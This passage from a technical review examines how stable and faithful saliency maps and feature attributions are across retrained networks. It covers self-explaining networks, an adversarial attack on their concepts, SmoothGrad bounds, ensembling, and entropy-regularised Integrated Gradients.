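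Neural networks were less stable. Across 20 small networks trained on the same dataset, 380 pairs of features (87 percent) were unstable. These SHAP scores were approximations based on random samples, so Caraker and colleagues also ran SHAP 20 times on a single network. Only 47 pairs (11 percent) were unstable. The order of worst perimeter and worst area changed 40 percent of the time between networks but never between runs on the same network. Most of the disagreement therefore came from differences between the networks rather than noise in SHAP, as one would expect from the objection to retraining tests.

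Unstable rankings are common in tabular data. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets, and 52 had at least one pair of correlated features whose order flipped in more than 10 percent of the models.

### What follows for image maps

The central argument also applies to a single image. If two networks rank two pixels in opposite orders, no complete ranking can agree with both. Neighbouring pixels are usually highly correlated, so this could happen for many pairs in an image.

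However, convolutional networks do not meet all the conditions that make opposite rankings inevitable. One condition is that swapping two features in any permitted model must give another permitted model. A plain network meets this condition because swapping the weights attached to two pixels gives another network of the same design. A convolutional network slides the same filters across the whole image, so swapping two input pixels usually produces a function that no network of the same design could compute. Researchers must therefore measure whether convolutional networks rank pixels in opposite orders, and the retraining comparisons on MNIST and other image datasets suggest that they often do.

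Caraker and colleagues go further and argue that explanations of single inputs are, on average, at least as unstable as rankings for a whole dataset. They reason that averaging over inputs reduces the noise in the gap between two features without changing the gap itself. But averaging can also shrink the gap. Suppose pixel 1 leads pixel 2 by 1.00 in one image and trails it by 1.02 in another, and each gap varies independently between networks with a standard deviation of 0.05. The order within each image will almost never change. But the average gap is only 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.035, so the overall ranking reverses in about 39 percent of networks. Objects appear in different places in different photographs, so a pixel that is crucial in one image may be irrelevant in the next, and rankings for a whole dataset may be poor evidence of how stable individual maps are.

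Their experiments include one image dataset, made up of 64-pixel pictures of the digits 0 and 1. With gradient-boosted models, 572 of the 2,016 pairs of pixels were unstable. This result also concerns average importance over many images, and the models were not neural networks.

Most people who use saliency maps do not need a complete ranking. They want to know which region matters, and it may be enough to learn that the two identical pixels together contribute 1.6, which models A, B and C agree on. The theorem does not limit agreement about groups of pixels, and it does not explain every disagreement about individual pixels. For example, the proof for correlated features does not explain why two networks might disagree about whether a lung or an uncorrelated patch of background matters more. The networks may really differ, or the method may be noisy, and only further experiments can determine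 which.

### Disagreement as a warning

Retraining tests can still be useful even if a mismatch does not prove that the explanation method is wrong. A mismatch is a reason not to treat one model's saliency map as a fact about the world. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set. Another training run could have produced an equally good model that works differently.

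Disagreement between the explanations of two accurate models matters whenever someone uses a saliency map to draw conclusions about a disease, a gene or human perception. A radiologist who reads a highlighted region as a sign of oedema is making a claim about the patient's lungs. If an equally accurate network highlights a different region, that claim needs more evidence, whether the difference comes from the networks or from the explanation method.

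Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models to approve or reject loans, using artificial data in which five kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, were correlated. For 43.2 percent of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason for rejection would have depended on which model the lender used. A lender with one fixed model could truthfully report that model's reason, but an applicant who took it as a reliable account of their own finances could be misled, because another equally reasonable model might have produced a different one.

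The warning does not apply to an engineer who only wants to know why one particular network made a mistake. The engineer needs to know that the saliency map is faithful to that network, which a retraining test cannot establish.

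## Ways to make explanations more consistent, and what they cost

Explanations can be inconsistent because of the network or the explanation method, so researchers have tried changing each. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) changed the network so that it computes its explanation as part of making a prediction, instead of needing one reconstructed afterwards.

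### Self-explaining networks

Like a linear model, a self-explaining network multiplies features by coefficients and adds up the products, but its coefficients depend on the input:

$$f(x) = \theta(x)^\top h(x) = \sum_i \theta_i(x)\,h_i(x)$$

The network has three parts. An encoder, h, turns the image into scores for a few concepts, such as how strongly a diagonal stroke is present. A second network, θ, computes a coefficient for each concept from the same image. An aggregator, usually a sum, combines the products of the concept scores and their coefficients into the score for a class. For example, if a diagonal stroke scores 0.9 with a coefficient of 3 and a loop scores 0.1 with a coefficient of −2, the class gets 2.7 − 0.2 = 2.5. The explanation consists of the concept scores and their coefficients. In the simplest version, h(x) = x, so the concepts are the pixels and the coefficients form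 a saliency map.

Without further constraints, the coefficients can mislead. Suppose the concepts are two pixels and the network has learned the score x₁x₂. It could compute this score with the coefficients (x₂, 0). At the input (0.5, 0.8) the score is 0.4 and the coefficients are (0.8, 0), so pixel 2 seems to have no effect, although covering it would reduce the score to zero.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore add a penalty during training that compares the coefficients with the gradient:

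$$\mathcal{L}_\theta(f) = \|\nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^\top J_x^h(x)\|$$

Here J contains the derivatives of the concept scores with respect to the pixels. If the coefficients were constant near x, the chain rule would make the two terms equal. In the two-pixel example the gradient is (0.8, 0.5), so the coefficients (0.8, 0) have a penalty of 0.5. Splitting the credit evenly, with coefficients of (0.4, 0.25), gives the same score and a penalty of 0.47. No coefficients can bring the penalty to zero for this function, because they would have to equal the gradient, and that would produce a score of 0.8 instead of 0.4. The penalty therefore also pushes the network towards simpler functions, which can reduce its accuracy.

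The full loss is

$$\text{classification error} + \lambda \cdot \text{penalty} + \xi \cdot \text{reconstruction error}$$

The weights λ and ξ set the strength of the last two terms. When the network learns its own concepts, a decoder rebuilds the image from the concept scores, and the reconstruction error measures how far the result is from the original. Users interpret a concept by looking at the training images that score highest on it.

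On MNIST, accuracy was 99.11 percent without the penalty and 98.7 percent at the strongest setting, λ = 1, a difference of about 41 errors in 10,000 images. On two tabular datasets, COMPAS and a breast cancer dataset, a stronger penalty also made the coefficients more stable but lowered accuracy somewhat, while a mild penalty often improved accuracy.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola then compared the input stability of self-explaining networks with that of the seven methods from their workshop paper. The self-explaining networks were substantially more stable on every dataset. Their test was also harder, because the researchers could use derivatives instead of Bayesian optimisation to find the worst neighbour. However, the ratio for a self-explaining network divides the change in its coefficients by the change in its concept scores, not in the pixels. Doubling every concept score and halving every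 coefficient would leave the predictions unchanged but divide the ratio by four, so the size of the advantage means little when the network learns its own concepts.

A low penalty does not guarantee stable coefficients either. The score ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has coefficients (1, −1) when pixel 1 is brighter and (0, 0) when pixel 2 is brighter. The coefficients match the gradient exactly on both sides, so the penalty is zero, but they jump where the pixels are equally bright.

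To measure faithfulness, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set one coefficient at a time to zero, recorded the drop in the predicted class's probability, and correlated the drops with the coefficients. They report that their model did better than LIME and SHAP. The test is arguably too favorable to their design, because setting θᵢ to zero removes exactly θᵢhᵢ from the class score. It would not detect the problem with the coefficients (0.8, 0) above, where setting the second coefficient to zero leaves the score unchanged, as the explanation suggests, even though covering the pixel itself changes the score greatly.

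Faithful coefficients are also of limited use if people can't tell what the concepts mean. *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) compared the five concepts learned by a self-explaining MNIST network with four that people had named: loops, vertical lines, horizontal lines and curvature. Three of the learned concepts corresponded well to a named one. The other two had no correlation stronger than 0.33 with any named concept.

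These stability results cover only changes to the input. A retrained encoder could learn different concepts, as sparse autoencoders often do, and the coefficients of the original and retrained networks would then not be comparable. The design is still in use, and *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025), for example, uses the same three-part loss.

### An attack on the concepts

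The penalty keeps the coefficients steady relative to the concept scores, but nothing keeps the concept scores steady relative to the image. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, exploited this gap. Using the original code, they trained a self-explaining network with 12 concepts on MNIST. They then took an image of one digit, such as a 9, and a target image of another, such as a 2, and searched for a slightly altered 9 that minimised

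$$\|h(x^*) - h(x_t)\|_2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_y(f(x^*), y)$$

The first term moves the concept scores of the altered image x* closer to those of the target xₜ, and the second discourages any change of label. Each pixel could change by up to 0.3.

The altered 9 still looked like a 9, and the network still classified it as one, but its concept scores were close to those of the 2. Zheng and colleagues repeated the attack over the whole test set, with 100 random targets. Measured by concept scores, an altered image was typically closer to an image of a different digit than a normal image is to its nearest neighbour of the same digit.

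The coefficients hardly changed, so the stability ratio can't detect this failure. If the coefficients move by 0.1 while the concept scores move by 2, the ratio is 0.05, and the explanation looks very stable. For the same change in the coefficients, an attack that changes the concept scores more makes the ratio even lower.

Zheng and colleagues had expected the coefficients to change as if the network were looking at a 2, and they leave the reason they didn't for further study. The coefficients may carry most of the information about the class, since those for a 9 produced the answer "9" even when multiplied by concept scores resembling those of a 2. If so, the explanation wrongly presents the concepts as the evidence for the prediction. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had deliberately put most of the network's capacity into θ, which produces the coefficients.

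Zheng and colleagues also attacked PrototypeDL, an earlier network that compares an image with learned example digits, called prototypes. Its concept scores are the distances to 15 prototypes and its coefficients are constant, so its stability ratio is zero everywhere. Before the attack, the nearest prototype to one image of a 2 was another 2, at a distance of 0.23. After the attack, the network still classified the image as a 2, but the nearest prototype was a 0, at 0.94, and the closest 2 was at 1.12.

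The attack allowed three times as much change per pixel as the search in the 2018 workshop paper, and it looked for the worst case, so it provides little evidence about the effect of ordinary image noise. The altered explanations may also be faithful in a narrow sense, since the encoder did compute those concept scores. In that case, the explanations correctly show that the network itself is unstable.

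Zheng and colleagues suggest training the encoder on attacked images or limiting how fast its scores can change. Such a limit would extend a bound on the coefficients from concept scores to pixels. If the coefficients change by at most L times the change in the concept scores, and the scores change by at most K times the change in the pixels, then the coefficients change by at most LK times the change in the pixels. Fel and colleagues' 1-Lipschitz networks impose this kind of limit on the whole network.

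### Smoothing the gradient

SmoothGrad works with an existing network. It averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. As the number of copies grows, this average approaches the gradient of a blurred score, in which each value is an average over nearby images. The blurring removes sudden jumps in the gradient. In the stray-pixel classifier, S = 2s + 0.8·ReLU(b − 0.1), the gradient for the corner pixel jumps from 0 to 0.8 at b = 0.1. SmoothGrad replaces the jump with a gradual rise, 0.8·Φ((b − 0.1)/σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

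| Corner pixel | Gradient | SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 | SmoothGrad, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at b = 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Value at b = 0.09 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Value at b = 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Steepest change per unit of b | unbounded | 3.2 | 1.6 |

Doubling the noise halves the steepest change. But SmoothGrad also gives the corner a score when it is black, although the network does not respond to small changes there.

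Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, state a general bound. If the length of the gradient never exceeds ∇f_max, the Lipschitz constant of SmoothGrad is at most

$$L = \frac{\nabla f_{\max}}{2\sigma}$$

For a maximum gradient of 2, the bound is 10 at σ = 0.1 and 5 at σ = 0.2. It does not depend on the number of pixels, so the bound is as tight for photographs as for small tables.

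The constant in the printed bound is too small by a factor of two. For the function |x|, the gradient has a maximum length of 1, and SmoothGrad changes at a rate of about 0.80/σ near zero, which exceeds the printed bound of 0.50/σ. The proof mistakenly uses the full area between two distributions' curves as their total variation distance, which is half that area. The corrected bound is ∇f_max/σ, which still halves when σ doubles.

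Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues also proved that SmoothGrad gives, on average, the same explanation as a simplified version of LIME that fits a linear model to the network's scores for noisy copies of the input. The bound therefore also applies to this version, but not to ordinary LIME, which weights the copies by distance and normally keeps only a few features.

The bound assumes infinitely many noisy copies. With a finite number, sampling noise remains, and halving it takes four times as many copies. In experiments on three tabular datasets, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues found that SmoothGrad became stable with about 200 copies, and with fewer when σ was smaller. So a large σ gives a steadier explanation in the limit, but getting close to that limit can take more computation.

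These results concern input stability. As a basic check on faithfulness, the paper proves that both methods recover a linear model's coefficients up to a common factor, but it does not measure how faithfully the methods explain the networks in the experiments.

### Stability across training sets against fidelity

Smoothing can also make maps more consistent between networks trained on different data. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2025) extends Bousquet and Elisseeff's stability framework from the loss to the saliency map. Its stability error measures how much replacing one training example can change a map's expected distance from the average map over many training sets.

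The proof compares two training runs whose data differ in a single example. The runs are identical until that example comes up, which is unlikely to happen early when the training set is large. After that, each step can widen the gap between the two sets of weights only by a limited amount, which bounds the difference between the final weights. It remains to determine how much that difference can change the map.

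For the plain gradient, a small change in the weights can matter a lot, because similar scores can have very different slopes. If two networks' scores differ by 0.01·sin(100x), they never differ by more than 0.01, but their gradients can differ by 1. SmoothGrad avoids the problem through an identity called Stein's lemma:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla f(x+z)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{z}{\sigma^2}\,f(x+z)\right]$$

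The right-hand side contains no derivative, so the SmoothGrad map depends only on the scores for noisy images. If two networks' scores for those images differ by at most δ, their maps differ by at most δ/σ. In the sine example, σ = 0.1 limits the difference between the maps to 0.1.

The resulting bound on the stability error shrinks as σ grows, in proportion to

$$\sigma^{-1/(\beta c+1)}$$

where β measures how sharply the slope of the training loss can change and c sets the learning rate. The improvement can be small. Doubling σ halves the bound if βc is close to zero, but lowers it by only 29 percent if βc = 1 and by 7 percent if βc = 9. The theory is better evidence that smoothing helps than of how much it helps.

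Smoothing moves the map away from the original gradient. Ye and Farnia call the average distance between the two the fidelity error, and prove that it is at most Λσ√m, where σ is the noise level, m is the number of input values, and Λ depends on the network's weights. Doubling the noise therefore doubles this limit. A large fidelity error doesn't necessarily make a map unfaithful, because a map can be far from the gradient at one exact image and still correctly describe how the network behaves around it.

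Retraining on thousands of slightly different datasets would have taken too much computation, so Ye and Farnia trained pairs of networks on separate parts of a dataset. They used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 500,000 images per network in the main ImageNet comparison. As σ increased, the Euclidean distance between the two networks' maps fell and the distance from the unsmoothed maps rose. When gradients cancel, averaging also shrinks the map, and this alone lowers the Euclidean distance, so their other measures are more informative. The table shows results for ImageNet with σ at 15 percent of the pixel range. Overlap is measured on the top 500 pixels of each map.

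| Networks compared | Method | SSIM, before and after smoothing | Overlap, before and after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different training images | Gradient | 0.163, 0.227 | 0.061, 0.122 |
| Different training images | Integrated Gradients | 0.270, 0.326 | 0.085, 0.163 |
| Different training images | Grad-CAM | 0.872, 0.846 | 0.110, 0.158 |
| Different training procedures | Gradient | 0.150, 0.179 | 0.050, 0.092 |
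| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | Gradient | 0.201, 0.201 | 0.047, 0.100 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | Integrated Gradients | 0.268, 0.242 | 0.053, 0.121 |

Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T are two recent image classifiers with different architectures. Smoothing increased the overlap in every comparison, but SSIM fell in two of them and the overlap remained low. For the gradient, two networks trained on different images shared about 57 of their top 500 pixels before smoothing and about 109 afterwards.

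Some of the extra agreement may come from the method rather than from anything the networks share, as in Bansal and colleagues' comparison of two substantially different classifiers.

Smoothing can even create disagreement between seeds. When the corner of the stray-pixel classifier's input image is black, the gradient map is (2, 0) under both seeds. With σ = 0.2, SmoothGrad gives (2, 0.25) under one seed and (2, −0.19) under the other. The noisy copies include images with a bright corner, which never appeared in training, and the two networks respond to them in opposite ways.

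Ye and Farnia recommend choosing σ to suit the purpose, favouring fidelity for debugging and stability for studying the phenomenon behind the data. They leave open how σ affects results on the randomisation tests, which SmoothGrad passed in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments.

### Explaining an ensemble

Woerl and colleagues reduced training noise by averaging the maps of many networks. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, also combined the networks' predictions and explained the combined model. For gradient maps, averaging the outputs gives the same result as averaging the maps, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients.

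Ley and colleagues trained 1,000 small networks on each of five financial datasets. The networks for each dataset differed only in their random starting weights. They then combined sets of up to 20 networks into ensembles and measured how similar the explanations of different ensembles were.

Since training many networks is expensive, they also tried two ways of getting more variety from a few. The first adds random noise to the first layer of a trained network, usually 50 times, and averages the resulting copies. The second uses a property called mode connectivity: it is often possible to find a curve between two networks' weights along which the loss stays nearly constant. Every point on the curve is then a usable network. With ω₁ and ω₂ for the weights of the two networks and θ for a trained bend in the curve, the path is

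$$\phi(t) = (1-t)^2\omega_1 + 2t(1-t)\theta + t^2\omega_2, \quad 0 \le t \le 1$$

The table gives the average chance that SmoothGrad explanations from two models agree on a person's five most important features and on the sign of each. Both ensembles start from four trained networks, and the one in the last column adds weight noise and connecting curves.

| Dataset | Features | Single networks | Plain ensembles | Ensembles with both additions |
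|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit (HELOC) | 23 | 6% | 25% | 55% |
| German Credit | 70 | 1% | 9% | 17% |
| Adult Income | 6 | 29% | 48% | 61% |
| Default Credit | 90 | 0% | 4% | 11% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 57% | 75% | 83% |

Agreement improved on every dataset but stayed low on the two with the most features. The measure of agreement is strict, since one different feature out of five counts as complete disagreement. On German Credit, the average share of top features that matched in sign rose from 50 percent for single networks to 76 percent for the best ensembles.

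The additions can greatly reduce the training needed. With plain gradients on HELOC, an ordinary ensemble needed 12 networks to reach about 40 percent agreement, while an ensemble with both additions needed only two. But with SHAP explanations on German Credit, connecting curves gave less agreement than simple averaging.

This method saves training but requires more computation at prediction time. Ten trained networks with 50 noisy copies each make 500 networks to run for every applicant. Ley and colleagues let the weight noise reduce test accuracy by at most 1 percent, and found that most ensembles were about as accurate as ordinary ones. The limit matters because similarity sometimes kept rising with more noise even as accuracy fell. Beyond some point, the networks agree partly because the noise has erased what they learned.

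Ensembling improves retraining consistency. Ley and colleagues measured accuracy and agreement but not faithfulness. Whether the explanation is faithful depends on which model makes the decision. In the example of the two identical pixels, an ensemble of model A, which uses only pixel 1, and model B, which uses only pixel 2, has the gradient (1, 1). This is correct for the ensemble but wrong for both of its members. A lender therefore can't use the ensemble's explanation as the reason for rejecting an applicant if a single network made the decision. It would have to make its decisions with the ensemble too.

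### Entropy-regularised Integrated Gradients

A recent method changes how Integrated Gradients divides the credit. At each step along its path, the original method credits a pixel with its gradient times its change in brightness, so noise in the gradient goes straight into the map. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, instead take the change in the network's score at each step and divide it among all the pixels, with shares of

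$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}$$

where gᵢ is the gradient at pixel i. The temperature τ controls how evenly the method spreads the credit. Among all the ways to divide it that give sensitive pixels a required minimum of weight, this formula is the most even, or in technical terms has the highest entropy.

Suppose two pixels have gradients of 2 and 0. At a temperature of τ = 3, their shares are 0.79 and 0.21. If a small change in the image raises the first gradient to 2.5, the shares become 0.89 and 0.11. At τ = 30, the same change moves the shares only from 0.53 and 0.47 to 0.55 and 0.45. Myana and colleagues proved a bound on the part of the map's change that comes from shifting shares. This bound is proportional to 1/τ, so doubling the temperature halves that bound. The rest of the change comes from the network's score, and its bound does not depend on τ.

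The method also has drawbacks. In the example, the second pixel receives a fifth of the credit, or almost half at the higher temperature, although it has no effect on the score at this step. A pixel that is black in both the baseline and the image also gets a share, although it cannot have contributed to the difference between their scores. The shares are never negative, so a pixel that lowers the score at some step gets the same credit as one that raises it just as strongly.

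Myana and colleagues tested the method on eleven networks, using ImageNet photographs and a dataset of pets. They applied 50 random perturbations to each image, changing each pixel by up to 0.1, and recorded the largest change in the map. Averaged over their stability measures, the new method was about 47 times as stable as the next-best one.

That figure depends heavily on the measure of stability. For ResNet-101, the largest change in the map was 0.000086, compared with 0.0100 for the next-best method, a factor of 116. But this measure favours any method with small scores. Relative to the size of the map and the image, the improvement for the same network was a factor of 12, and it ranged from 1.4 to 13 across the six ImageNet networks. Even the relative measure favours evenly spread credit, because adding the same amount to every pixel's score makes a map larger without making it change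 more.

Myana and colleagues tested faithfulness by removing or revealing pixels in order of importance and tracking the network's confidence or accuracy. The new method did about as well as the strongest alternatives, with an average lead of 0.44 percent on ImageNet. These tests use only the order of the pixels, as the paper acknowledges, so they would not detect credit that the method gives equally to relevant and irrelevant pixels. The maps also matched object outlines about 24 percent better on average, but a network does not necessarily use the whole object.

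A very low temperature τ gives most of the credit to a few pixels with large and possibly noisy gradients, while a very high one makes the map almost uniform. Myana and colleagues found that τ = 3 worked well for several networks, but the right value depends on the scale of the scores, since multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the squared gradients by 100.

A higher temperature τ improved measured input stability, but it may not also give useful agreement between retrained networks. As τ grows, every pixel's score approaches the same value, (S(x) − S(x′))/N for N pixels. Two retrained networks with similar values of S(x) and S(x′) would then have nearly identical maps, but the maps would no longer show which pixels either network had learned to use.
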